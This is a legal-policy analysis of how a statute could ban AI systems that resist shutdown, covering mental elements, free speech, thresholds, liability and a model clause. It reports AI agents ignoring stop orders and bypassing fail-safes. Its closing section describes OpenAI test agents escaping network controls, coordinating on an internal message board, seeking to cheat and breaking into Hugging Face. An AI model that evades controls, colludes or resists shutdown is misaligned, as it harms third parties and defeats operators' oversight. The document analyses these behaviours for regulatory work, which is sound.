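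Drafters can also let developers ask before they act. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village had a procedure for requesting an interpretation, which Flipside never used, and the Court counted such procedures in favour of business regulation. An AI statute might require the regulator to say within 30 days whether a described system is lawful, and protect anyone who relies on the answer. If the regulator approved a dangerous system by mistake, the developer couldn't be guilty for the period before the regulator withdrew its approval.

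### What the accused must have known

Proof of knowledge can also help a technical law survive a vagueness challenge. JD Supra's *US v Zhen Zhou Wu* describes an appeal by two exporters convicted under the Arms Export Control Act. They argued that the rules on which electronics counted as military were unconstitutionally vague. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the exporters were well aware that they were breaking the law.

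When a criminal statute doesn't mention knowledge, a court may still require prosecutors to prove it. Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had modified with machine-gun parts, and he testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that his ignorance didn't matter. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government had to prove that he knew the rifle could fire automatically, though not that he knew the law required him to register it. The justices stressed that millions of Americans own guns lawfully and that the offence carried up to ten years in prison. They distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades because people who own grenades should expect the law to regulate them.

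Someone who downloads a popular coding model is in a position like Staples's. A model that blocks one stop order in 500 looks to its users like one that never does, so a court would probably require proof that the accused knew about the resistance. A laboratory training the most powerful model in the world looks more like the owner of the grenades. But in *Staples* the Court was interpreting a statute that did not specify a mental state. Congress can usually set a lower standard by stating it in the statute, as the Sanders–Casar bill does by requiring recklessness.

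In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal law that banned the sale of items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court judged an item's purpose by its objective features and likely use, and required proof that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs. A ban on systems "made or adapted for use in resisting shutdown" could work the same way. Training examples that reward a model for ignoring stop orders would be objective evidence of design, and a label reading "for research only" wouldn't protect a seller who knew what most buyers did with the product. This wording should survive a court challenge, but it doesn't cover a model that learned to resist shutdown by accident.

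Suppose Congress instead forbids anyone to operate a system that resists authorised attempts to stop it, and three companies each operate one. The first never tested its model, the second tested its model and found no resistance, and the third found the resistance but kept the model in service.

| Mental element | Never tested | Tested, found nothing | Found it, kept operating |
|---|---|---|---|
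| None (strict liability) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Liable if a careful company would have tested | Liable only if the test was inadequate | Liable |
| Recklessness | Liable if it ignored a substantial risk that it was aware of | Usually not liable | Liable |
| Knowledge | Not liable, unless it deliberately avoided finding out | Not liable | Liable |

The entry for recklessness in the middle column depends on how large the test was relative to the deployment. A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, so executives who deploy it where customers issue a million stop orders a day have arguably ignored a serious risk. The same test result would be a good defence for a company with 50 customers.

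Knowledge is the safest standard for a prison sentence, but a company that never tested its model for the banned capability would escape conviction unless prosecutors could prove wilful blindness. To find wilful blindness, the Supreme Court requires that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A separate duty to test would solve most of this problem, because a company always knows whether it ran a required test.

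Hernández argues for strict liability because companies would otherwise exploit every ambiguity. Her examples, such as European product liability, data-protection fines and American export controls, support strict liability for civil penalties. They don't show that a court would accept it for a 20-year sentence, and criminal convictions under American export law require proof of wilfulness. Her best reply is that rich companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Congress could answer this by setting fines as a share of revenue or by stopping the system, without imprisoning an engineer who had no reason to suspect a fault.

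Drafters need to treat attempts separately from completed violations. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders' office describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's prohibitions. American courts generally convict people of an attempt only if they intended the result, so recklessness wouldn't normally be enough. The word "circumvent" is a bigger problem because it could cover a company that deliberately keeps its model just below a legal limit. Drafters can limit the word to concealment and sham transactions, but some clever evasions would then be lawful.

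### Code, weights and the First Amendment

A ban on publishing weights gives the defence its best free-speech argument. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused for both the source code and the paper explaining it. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the decision is not binding (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

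In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Both cases concerned text that a programmer had written and other programmers could read.

Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because even an expert can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion and expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. They say the appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to protect object code. On Rozenshtein's more careful account, the court expressly left that question open, so the case doesn't settle whether the First Amendment covers weights.

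Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that the comparison to object code is mistaken. He treats a language model's weights as data encoding a collection of human speech that engineers have selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and he considers the choice between them editorial. He also doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the pits on a compact disc either.

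Paradis's answer on readability is convincing. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its code is unreadable, and that limits on weights could violate users' rights if people needed the weights to use a model. That exception is narrow, though, because most people use models on the developer's servers. Paradis's argument about editorial choice would be strong against a law on which news sources a developer may train on, but it is weaker against a shutdown rule, which treats a model trained on Fox and one trained on MSNBC alike.

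Courts have also not decided how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protection and discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's death. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and the parties later settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, but not to give the model rights of its own. The working definition of resistance mostly avoids this dispute because it penalises a model's words only when a lie to the operator prevents a stop. Empty threats and failed deceptions therefore remain lawful, even though they may be useful warnings.

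### The likely level of review

The level of review often decides a free-speech case. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law may not burden much more speech than that interest requires. If a court finds that model weights aren't speech, the law usually needs only a rational basis.

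Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely standard for a rule about published weights. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that a law forcing the sale of TikTok restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data, and it upheld the law unanimously. A court could make the same assumption about weights and ask whether Congress was worried about operators losing control. A statute would be harder to defend if its sponsors said they wanted to suppress models that expressed opinions they disliked.

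Breadth is again a problem, because a ban on publishing any model "able to" disable a stop command would remove nearly every open coding model, including many that users can stop by closing a laptop. The government would struggle to show that it needs so broad a ban to keep shutdown under control. A rule about running systems is much easier to defend, because an agent that blocks an operator's command is acting on a computer, whether or not publishing its weights is protected speech. But such a rule would not apply to published models until somebody runs them, so it could not stop dangerous weights from spreading.

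Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size of language models, so on his view a training ban with a compute limit would be harder to defend in court than a rule about dangerous behaviour. He accepts that legislators could regulate hazardous capabilities more directly. This is a problem for drafters, who like compute limits because they are easy to measure.

Requiring permission before release raises a further objection, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning government controls on speech before publication. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for models if it has proper procedures. They think classifying AI research as secret would be far harder to defend, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Their paper is useful, but it isn't settled authority. According to the publisher's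 page for Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which covers the same project, the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise and the analysis is a starting point.

The classic model for such procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator might get 60 days to test a model and then have to seek a court order to keep it unpublished. If the tests take 90 days, the developer could publish on day 61, and nobody can recall open weights after they are released.

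The statute should also exclude research papers and human-readable code. Bernstein's paper was the clearest example of speech in his case, and a paper on how training causes shutdown resistance would be just as clearly speech. Training data may be protected too, since it often consists of ordinary sentences. With this exclusion, someone could lawfully publish complete instructions for making a model that resists shutdown, and the statute would apply only when another person followed those instructions.

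Courts don't always grant early relief to publishers of files with a dangerous function. Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States* summarises a suit over computer files for making guns. The publisher argued that a requirement to get approval before publishing was a prior restraint and too vague. The judge agreed that the publisher was suffering irreparable injury but refused a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown it was likely to win. Open-weight developers could likewise be unable to publish for years while their case continued.

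### Models that were lawful when made

The Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were lawful at the time. A statute passed in 2027 therefore can't make it a crime to have trained a model in 2025, but it can probably forbid keeping the model after a stated date. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize and destroy liquor that a man had bought before the state banned possession. A drafter should still give owners time, perhaps 180 days, to change, surrender or delete their models. The banned systems would stay in private hands during that period, and some owners would make copies.

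Owners would also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) required payment when the government took part of farmers' raisin crop. An order to delete dangerous weights seems closer to *Miller*, so the government would more likely owe compensation if it took the weights for its own use.

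If the government destroyed a superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar propose, a court would probably be more willing to excuse it from compensating the owner than if it destroyed an ordinary coding model with a repairable fault. The statute could reduce compensation claims by letting owners keep any model they can fix so that it can be shut down, and by ordering destruction only when repair fails. However, this would leave more models in existence, and a repair may not last if someone later fine-tunes a copy.

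For licensed models, Mark and Scher advise legislators to say exactly when a developer acquires an "entitlement", because due process requires fair procedures before the government takes one away. The regulator would have more freedom if licences expired every year with no right of renewal than if they were permanent. But developers would then find it harder to raise money for a model they might have to withdraw after twelve months.

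In June 2026, the government issued an export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review about the order, the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, an exception that reflects the First Amendment's concern for access to information. A ban that borrowed those rules might therefore exempt open-weight models once enough people had copied them. Congress could remove the exception for weights, but that would revive the dispute about speech.

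### Letting an agency write the definition

Congress may let an agency fill in details, including details of a crime, if the statute gives the agency enough guidance. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The law listed factors to consider and set time limits. An AI statute could similarly let a regulator set the permitted stopping time, the test and the pass mark within stated ranges. A power to forbid "any dangerous capability" would be much more open to legal challenge, particularly if violations carried a 20-year prison sentence.

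Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress writes "subverts shutdown" without defining it, a regulator's definition may persuade a judge but won't bind one. The decision still allows Congress to delegate expressly, for example by writing that an authorised stop means "an instruction that meets standards the Secretary sets by rule". The agency then has authority to set those standards, but only within the limits Congress wrote. A power to set stopping times, for instance, wouldn't let it ban self-copying.

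Relying on an older, general statute is riskier. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the June order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government exceeded its powers under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Mark and Scher conclude that regulators need new legislation, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides questions of great economic and political importance.

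Even when a rule is valid, a jury must decide whether the defendant broke it. In the exporters' case, the appeals court upheld most of the convictions but vacated two counts because the trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's later finding that the parts were military goods, which violated the defendants' right to a jury trial. An AI regulator could publish a test in advance, but prosecutors would still have to prove to a jury that the accused's model failed it. They would need the saved weights, the logs and a witness who could explain them. Mark and Scher also fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, but a regulator that tried to save time by naming banned models after the fact would run into the same problem as the State Department.

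## Fitting the ban to developers of every size

A large AI company can afford the saved weights, logs and expert witnesses that such a trial needs, but a student who has downloaded a model usually can't. The Sanders–Casar ban would bind both, while most other American proposals apply only to large developers. A drafter who wants to bind everyone has to work out how someone with no lawyer and no testing budget could obey the law.

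### Why duties have thresholds and bans often don't

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year in revenue from a very expensive system. Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), would require a published safety framework only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would fit its audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic has lobbied for a threshold based on harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the company's bill would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring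 more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

Writing reports and hiring auditors costs money, so legislators exempt developers who can't afford it from these requirements. A ban is supposed to cost nothing to anyone who doesn't do the forbidden thing, so it needs no revenue threshold, just as a law against poisoning wells needs none. The EU's AI Act follows this logic in exempting free, open-source systems from most of its duties but not from its list of banned practices.

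Nobody can be sure that a model lacks a capability without testing it. A ban that applies to every developer therefore implicitly requires all of them to test their models, including the small developers whom legislators have exempted from almost every other duty.

The words "any person" can also cover fewer developers than they seem to. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill prohibits "any person" from deploying an advanced system without complying, as Congress Docket summarises it, but a system counts as advanced only above 10^26 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban that has no threshold with a pause that applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After the pause, a company that builds or sells such systems would need a federal charter. A hobbyist would not, but could still go to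 prison for breaking the ban.

### The same weights in richer and poorer hands

The best argument for applying the ban to every developer is that the danger comes from the model itself. If a laboratory's model has learned to disable stop commands, a copy on someone else's computer can do the same, regardless of that person's revenue. Casar wants "no one, anywhere" to build AI that people can't control, as the Orlando Advocate quotes him, and Governor Newsom made a similar point about size when he vetoed SB 1047. Someone who built a self-replicating AI worm would probably have no revenue, and Anthropic has warned that such a worm could spread without data centres, Tom's Hardware reports.

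Thresholds also give companies a reason to restructure. A laboratory could train a model in one company, sell it through a second and hold the customer contracts in a third. To counter this, Lieu's bill adds in the revenue of affiliates, and Ball counts two firms as affiliates if one owns a quarter of the other's voting shares or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. But Lieu's threshold refers to revenue from a particular technology, so a company with three large models that earn $400 million each could argue that none of them reaches $500 million.

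Revenue is still a fair guide to how many people a faulty product can harm, though not to who might release a worm. A rich company can run a model on thousands of chips and connect it to millions of customers' accounts, while a student's copy may have access to one laptop and one email address. The clearest reported failure of a stop command also happened at a large developer. According to Tom's Hardware, an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before people stopped it manually.

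### What universal scope costs a small developer

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model every week, at $400 a time, and the law requires a full test of 20,000 trials after each change. If a trial costs 20 cents in computing, each test costs $4,000, so the start-up spends about $21,000 a year on training and $208,000 on tests. (These prices are invented, and trials with long agent sessions could cost far more.) A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could run the same tests for about 0.002% of that revenue. A fixed testing cost therefore favors large firms over small ones, even when the same rules apply to both.

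Ball's draft is based on this concern. It would apply transparency rules "only to the largest AI developers" to avoid burdening small businesses, and it warns that a patchwork of state rules would impede competition, especially for start-ups and open-source groups. Legislators who take extreme risks seriously have shared this concern. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress said the government should address such risks while ensuring that new requirements "do not bar new entrants".

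A company's technical ability matters as well as its money. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks Lieu's bill is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, she notes that most businesses using such a product lack the technical ability to add shutdown controls to it. She expects the revenue threshold to ease fears that the bill would apply to these businesses.

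Fear of prosecution is harder to measure. Ganglani (2026), a software developer, assures people who build apps on top of AI that they are "not the target" of the Sanders–Casar bill in his blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He also worries about the bill's list of precursors, because automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the best, is a weak form of self-improvement. He is probably right about whom the sponsors want to prosecute, but a programmer whom the text covers still has reason to worry, because a later administration may choose different targets.

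These objections are strong against requiring everyone to test, but much weaker against forbidding everyone to build a worm or to keep using an agent they know ignores stop commands, because people can obey those prohibitions without a laboratory. The ban should therefore apply to everyone, while the duties to test and report should increase with the size of the model and its number of users.

### How thresholds age

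Any threshold for the testing duty will need regular revision. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets roughly 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Training a model with 10^25 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, this costs $14 million to $21 million.

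Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to one twenty-seventh after three years. The table assumes this rate and constant chip prices.

| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | Chip-hours | Cost now | Cost of the same ability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | 0.7 million | $1.4–2.1 million | $50,000–80,000 |
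| 10^25 | The Sanders–Casar pause | 7 million | $14–21 million | $0.5–0.8 million |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 70 million | $140–210 million | $5–8 million |

These costs cover the computing for one successful run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. How fast they will fall is also uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models up to 2023 and estimated that the required computation halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the slow end of that range cuts the cost of today's 10^25-operation model to $2.3–3.5 million, and the fast end to $95,000–140,000. The study measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the ability to get round a shutdown becomes cheaper at the same pace.

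A threshold in dollars, like the $100 million in Lieu's bill, becomes outdated faster than one in operations, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a model and better chips also reduce the price of each operation. At the threefold rate, a model that costs $140–210 million to train today would cost less than $100 million within about four to eight months, even if chip prices never fell.

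A regulator can respond by lowering the limit or raising it. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to cut a limit of 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 after three years, which would bring in many start-ups and universities. To keep covering only the richest few laboratories, it would have to raise the limit as their budgets grow, and the law would stop covering models as able as today's best. Lowering the limit makes sense for someone who thinks today's best models are already dangerous, while raising it makes more sense for someone worried about whatever the leading laboratories build next.

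Open-weight models weaken a compute threshold sooner than falling training costs do. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated the gap at about a year, so the figure depends heavily on the date and the method of measurement. If the lag is close to three months, someone who wants a particular ability can download a slightly weaker model and adapt it for a few hundred dollars, using far less compute than any limit, instead of waiting three years for training to become affordable.

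### Who answers for an open model

A statute that forbids "the developer" to do something has to specify whom it means, because different people may build, modify and deploy the same model. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights. A freelancer fine-tunes a copy to keep working even when its user tells it to stop, then uploads the result to a site that hosts models. A shopkeeper downloads it and connects it to the shop's ordering system, where it ignores an instruction to stop and buys 900 kettles.

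Ball's draft gives "developer" a workable meaning. A developer is someone who decides what the training is for and then performs or directs the training or the release. Anyone who fine-tunes a model is "a developer of that fine-tuned model". The laboratory is therefore the developer of the January model, and the freelancer of the March model. A deployer offers a system for others to use, and a user only uses it, so the shopkeeper is a user if the shopkeeper runs the agent for the shop alone.

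The freelancer is the easiest person to blame, but also the easiest for a statute to miss. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means about $5–7 million of computing, far more than the freelancer's few hundred dollars. This threshold makes sense for duties such as documenting a model, but it works poorly for a shutdown ban, because a small set of examples can change whether a model stops. The better test is whether the modification affected how the system responds to an attempt to stop it. A discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines "material modification" and "substantial modification" separately, which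 suggests that drafters in Congress see a need for more than one category.

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights should be liable for what a competent test at the time of release would have revealed. It can't recall the weights or see what strangers do with them, but before release it can find out how the model behaves after ordinary further training. No sensible company would publish weights if the law made it liable for every later alteration, but with no liability for alterations, a company could publish a model that would ignore its users after one easy change.

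The hosting site's responsibility depends on what it does with the file. A site that only stores weights is like a warehouse, and it may hold far too many files to test. If it also runs the model for visitors and charges by the hour, it controls the servers, the permissions and the stop command, so it should be held responsible as an operator.

The shopkeeper can't inspect billions of weights but decides what the agent may spend and whether anyone can cut it off. When a company fine-tunes a vendor's model and harm follows, contracts help settle who should pay, Bhargava told TechTarget, but someone must still prove what caused the harm, which is complicated. She added that some states won't accept the excuse "we don't control the model" from a developer or a deployer. With open weights there is rarely a negotiated contract, only a licence that usually disclaims all responsibility, and a licence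 can't transfer criminal guilt.

Ball suggests that courts consider "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the setting where the harm occurred. Under this test, responsibility would usually fall on the shopkeeper or the freelancer rather than the laboratory. The definition fits criminals less well, because someone who runs an agent on a hacked server has no legal authority there and so lacks material control. Ball wrote it for civil lawsuits between parties who mostly operate lawfully, and a criminal statute should drop the legal authority requirement.

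### Making the ban affordable to obey

Most small developers and users run models that someone else trained. The regulator could test popular models and publish a fingerprint of each version that passes. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one of the weights. The law could then presume that anyone who runs an unaltered copy has chosen a suitable model. The presumption shouldn't extend to the rest of the system, because a suitable model can still be hard to stop if its operator lets it edit its own controls. Hobbyists often run compressed copies because the full weights don't fit in a home computer's memory. Compression changes the fingerprint, so the regulator would have to approve the common compressed versions too.

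For altered models, the government could provide free tests. If 10,000 small developers each took one $4,000 test a year, the computing would cost $40 million a year, which a levy on the largest companies could cover. The number of trials required could depend on how the model is used. For a scheduling tool that receives 20 stop orders a day, 300 clean trials would rule out a rate above about one ignored order every five days. That rate may be tolerable for a scheduling tool, but it is not for a hospital's drug pump. Free tests would create queues, so the law should let developers keep operating while they wait, unless they already know of a problem.

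Universities need permission to build models with the banned capability for research. A licence lets officials check a laboratory's security beforehand, but a doctoral student might wait a year for one. Prior notice is enough for models that would pose little danger outside containment. The researcher would name a responsible person, describe the isolated computers and start work at once, and the regulator could inspect later. A model near the frontier would justify a licence, because a mistake with it could be much worse. Groups that want to repeat one another's experiments also need copies of the weights, so the rules should allow transfers between registered laboratories.

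A safe harbour can be simple enough to explain in two pages of instructions with pictures, which would protect more hobbyists than a 90-page standard. For example, someone who runs an agent on one computer with an ordinary power switch, and gives it no access to other machines, already has an excellent way to stop it, so the law could declare that arrangement sufficient.

Lower fines for small firms help less than they appear to. The EU's AI Act caps the fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €140,000. Read literally, the rule also sets a maximum of zero for a start-up that has raised €300 million and sold nothing. An American version could base the percentage on a firm's revenue or its annual spending, whichever is larger.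 No formula for fines would reassure a programmer who is afraid of prison, so the statute's mental element has to provide that reassurance.

### The assembled prohibition

The following illustrative text combines the prohibitions, mental elements and defences best supported by existing laws and court cases. "Resists shutdown" has the meaning given in the working definition.

> (1) A person must not put an AI system into service, keep it in service or publish its weights if its resistance to shutdown is foreseeable and reproducible and the person has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Internal and personal use count as service.
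>
> (2) A person must not make, adapt or supply an AI system for use in resisting shutdown. A court must judge what a system is for by its training, design and marketing.
>
> (3) A breach of this section carries a civil penalty. It is a crime only if the person knew that the system resisted shutdown or, under paragraph (2), knew of the features that suited it to that use.
>
> (4) A person has taken adequate measures if (a) the system uses an unaltered approved model and the controls that the regulator recommends for it; (b) the system passed the official test within the past year and no later change could affect how it stops; (c) the system runs on a single computer that the person can switch off, and it has no access to another computer on which it could run; or (d) in the case of published weights, the model passed the official test after testers fine-tuned it on ordinary data. This paragraph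 does not protect a person who knows that the measures have failed.
>
> (5) Paragraphs (1) and (2) do not apply to testing or research on an isolated system. A person who trains a system to resist shutdown must notify the regulator first and may give copies only to others who have done so.
>
> (6) A person who only stores or transmits other people's files breaches this section only if the person fails to remove a file within 48 hours after the regulator identifies it as unlawful.
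>
> (7) A publisher who meets paragraph (4)(d) is not liable for another person's later changes.
>
> (8) Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^25 operations, or offers a system to more than 100,000 people, must submit it for the official test and report any resistance within 30 days. The regulator must review both figures every year.
>
> (9) Publishing a research paper or human-readable code does not breach this section.

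The most important choice, in paragraph (4)(d), is what data testers may use to fine-tune an open model. If they could use examples of resistance, they could probably make any good coding model fail, and the law would ban nearly all of them. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, such as customer-service conversations, shows whether resistance appears by accident. The publisher can pass this test, and anyone who adds resistance deliberately breaches paragraph (2). However, a malicious person can still download an approved model and train it to resist. A legislature unwilling to accept this risk would need a separate clause against strong open-weight models.

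Possession alone isn't an offence here, so an owner can keep a model while repairing it or waiting for a test. This also protects someone who collects dangerous models but hasn't yet used them. Paragraph (8) reintroduces thresholds, which become outdated, but a model below them is exempt only from the compulsory test and is still subject to the ban.

### Five developers under the clause

The table compares the clause with a ban on making, having or supplying any system "able to" resist, and with a duty that applies only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

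| Developer | "Able to" ban | Revenue threshold | Assembled clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Illegal once the model can edit a stop script | Bound | Lawful if the system passes the test before use |
| Start-up adapting an open model | Illegal from the download | Not bound | Lawful after a free test |
| University training a model to resist | Illegal without a special exemption | Not bound | Lawful in isolation, with notice |
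| Hobbyist with a self-restarting agent | Illegal | Not bound | Lawful while the agent stays on one computer |
| Site hosting weights | Illegal | Not bound, unless it earns enough by running models | Lawful if it removes files on notice |

The laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to use it to write the laboratory's own software. In the official test, the system ignores 40 of 20,000 stop orders, well above the illustrative limit of 12. The laboratory may keep the weights and study them, but using the system unchanged would be a crime because the laboratory now knows about the resistance. It moves the stop controls to separate hardware, and the system fails only 3 times in the next test, so the laboratory may use the model internally. If it published the weights, strangers would run the model without that hardware, so the model would first have to stop reliably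 on its own, even after testers had fine-tuned it.

A start-up with twelve employees adapts an open model to process insurance claims. Its training data rewards finished claims, and as a side effect the new model ignores about 1 stop order in 100. Because the start-up altered the weights, the presumption for approved models no longer protects it. If it skips the free test and customers can't stop the agent, the regulator may seek a civil penalty and argue that the fault was foreseeable because researchers have published similar results. Nobody at the start-up knew about the fault, so nobody goes to prison. The original publisher isn't liable either if its model passed the test. Weekly updates are still awkward to test, but the regulator could allow a short automatic check after each one and require the full test once a year.

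A research group at the university deliberately trains a small model to block its own shutdown. Paragraph (2) would forbid this whatever the reason, but the research exemption makes it lawful if the group notifies the regulator before training and keeps the model isolated. The group may publish a paper and share the weights with another registered group. A student who takes a copy home and runs it on a networked laptop loses the exemption, and may have committed a crime because the student knows what the model does. The university should explain this clearly to its students.

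The hobbyist has an agent that sorts photographs on a home computer, and a supervising program restarts it after every crash. Those restarts are harmless because nobody ordered a stop. But the hobbyist never set up a proper stop command, so they stop the agent by killing its process, and thirty seconds later the supervising program starts it again. That is resistance under the working definition, because the agent has resumed contrary to an authorised stop. Paragraph (4)(c) still makes the arrangement lawful, because the hobbyist can switch off the computer. That protection ends if the hobbyist gives the agent the password to a rented server, where a second copy could keep running. The hobbyist would then need either an approved model with the recommended controls or a test.

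The hosting site stores two million models and can't test them all, so it may leave each file up until the regulator identifies it as unlawful. The site then has 48 hours to remove the file. Only a notice from the regulator begins this period, because competitors and pranksters would otherwise send false complaints about popular models. A site that disagrees can challenge the notice in court, but it must remove the file in the meantime or risk a penalty. If the site also offers a button that runs a model on its own servers, it has put a system into service, and paragraph (1) applies to it as it would to the laboratory, so it would probably offer the button only for approved models. Users may have downloaded the corrupted file thousands of times before the notice arrives, and the site can't retrieve those copies.

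## Finding and punishing violations

A hosting site can remove a corrupted model within 48 hours only after somebody has found out what is wrong with it. Finding out is much easier at a large laboratory, which keeps logs and has many employees, than in the home of someone altering a downloaded model. But even a large laboratory can miss what its own systems are doing, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when agents it was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

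### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

To measure its models' full hacking ability, OpenAI gave agents exercises in exploiting flawed software and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on those exercises got round the network controls, left one another messages on an internal server and looked for ways to cheat.

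OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What someone noticed | What OpenAI did |
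|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | After agents overloaded a server, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, blocked the known route and resumed tests on July 7 |
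| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | An alert led staff to stolen passwords that Hugging Face had also traced | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents. Under a law that gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, OpenAI would say the period began on July 20, but a prosecutor might say it began in May.

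### Which methods work on whom

An incident gets reported only if someone recognises it and tells the right person. Inspectors rely less on the company's judgment because they can compare its alerts with its decisions. An inspector reading the June 27 alert could have asked why the test was still running. Employees can ask the same question if the law protects them. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million, and an AI regulator could do the same.

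Compute records would have been little help, because they show how many chips a company used and for how long, not what its agents did with them. They are good evidence of an oversized training run, but someone who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a model on a rented chip looks like any other customer in them.

| Source of evidence | Large laboratory | Person altering an open model at home |
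|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Useful if staff recognise the incident | Only a victim is likely to report |
| Inspection | Officials can compare logs, alerts and decisions | Police need a warrant and a particular suspect |
| Compute records | Show large training runs | The job is too small to stand out |
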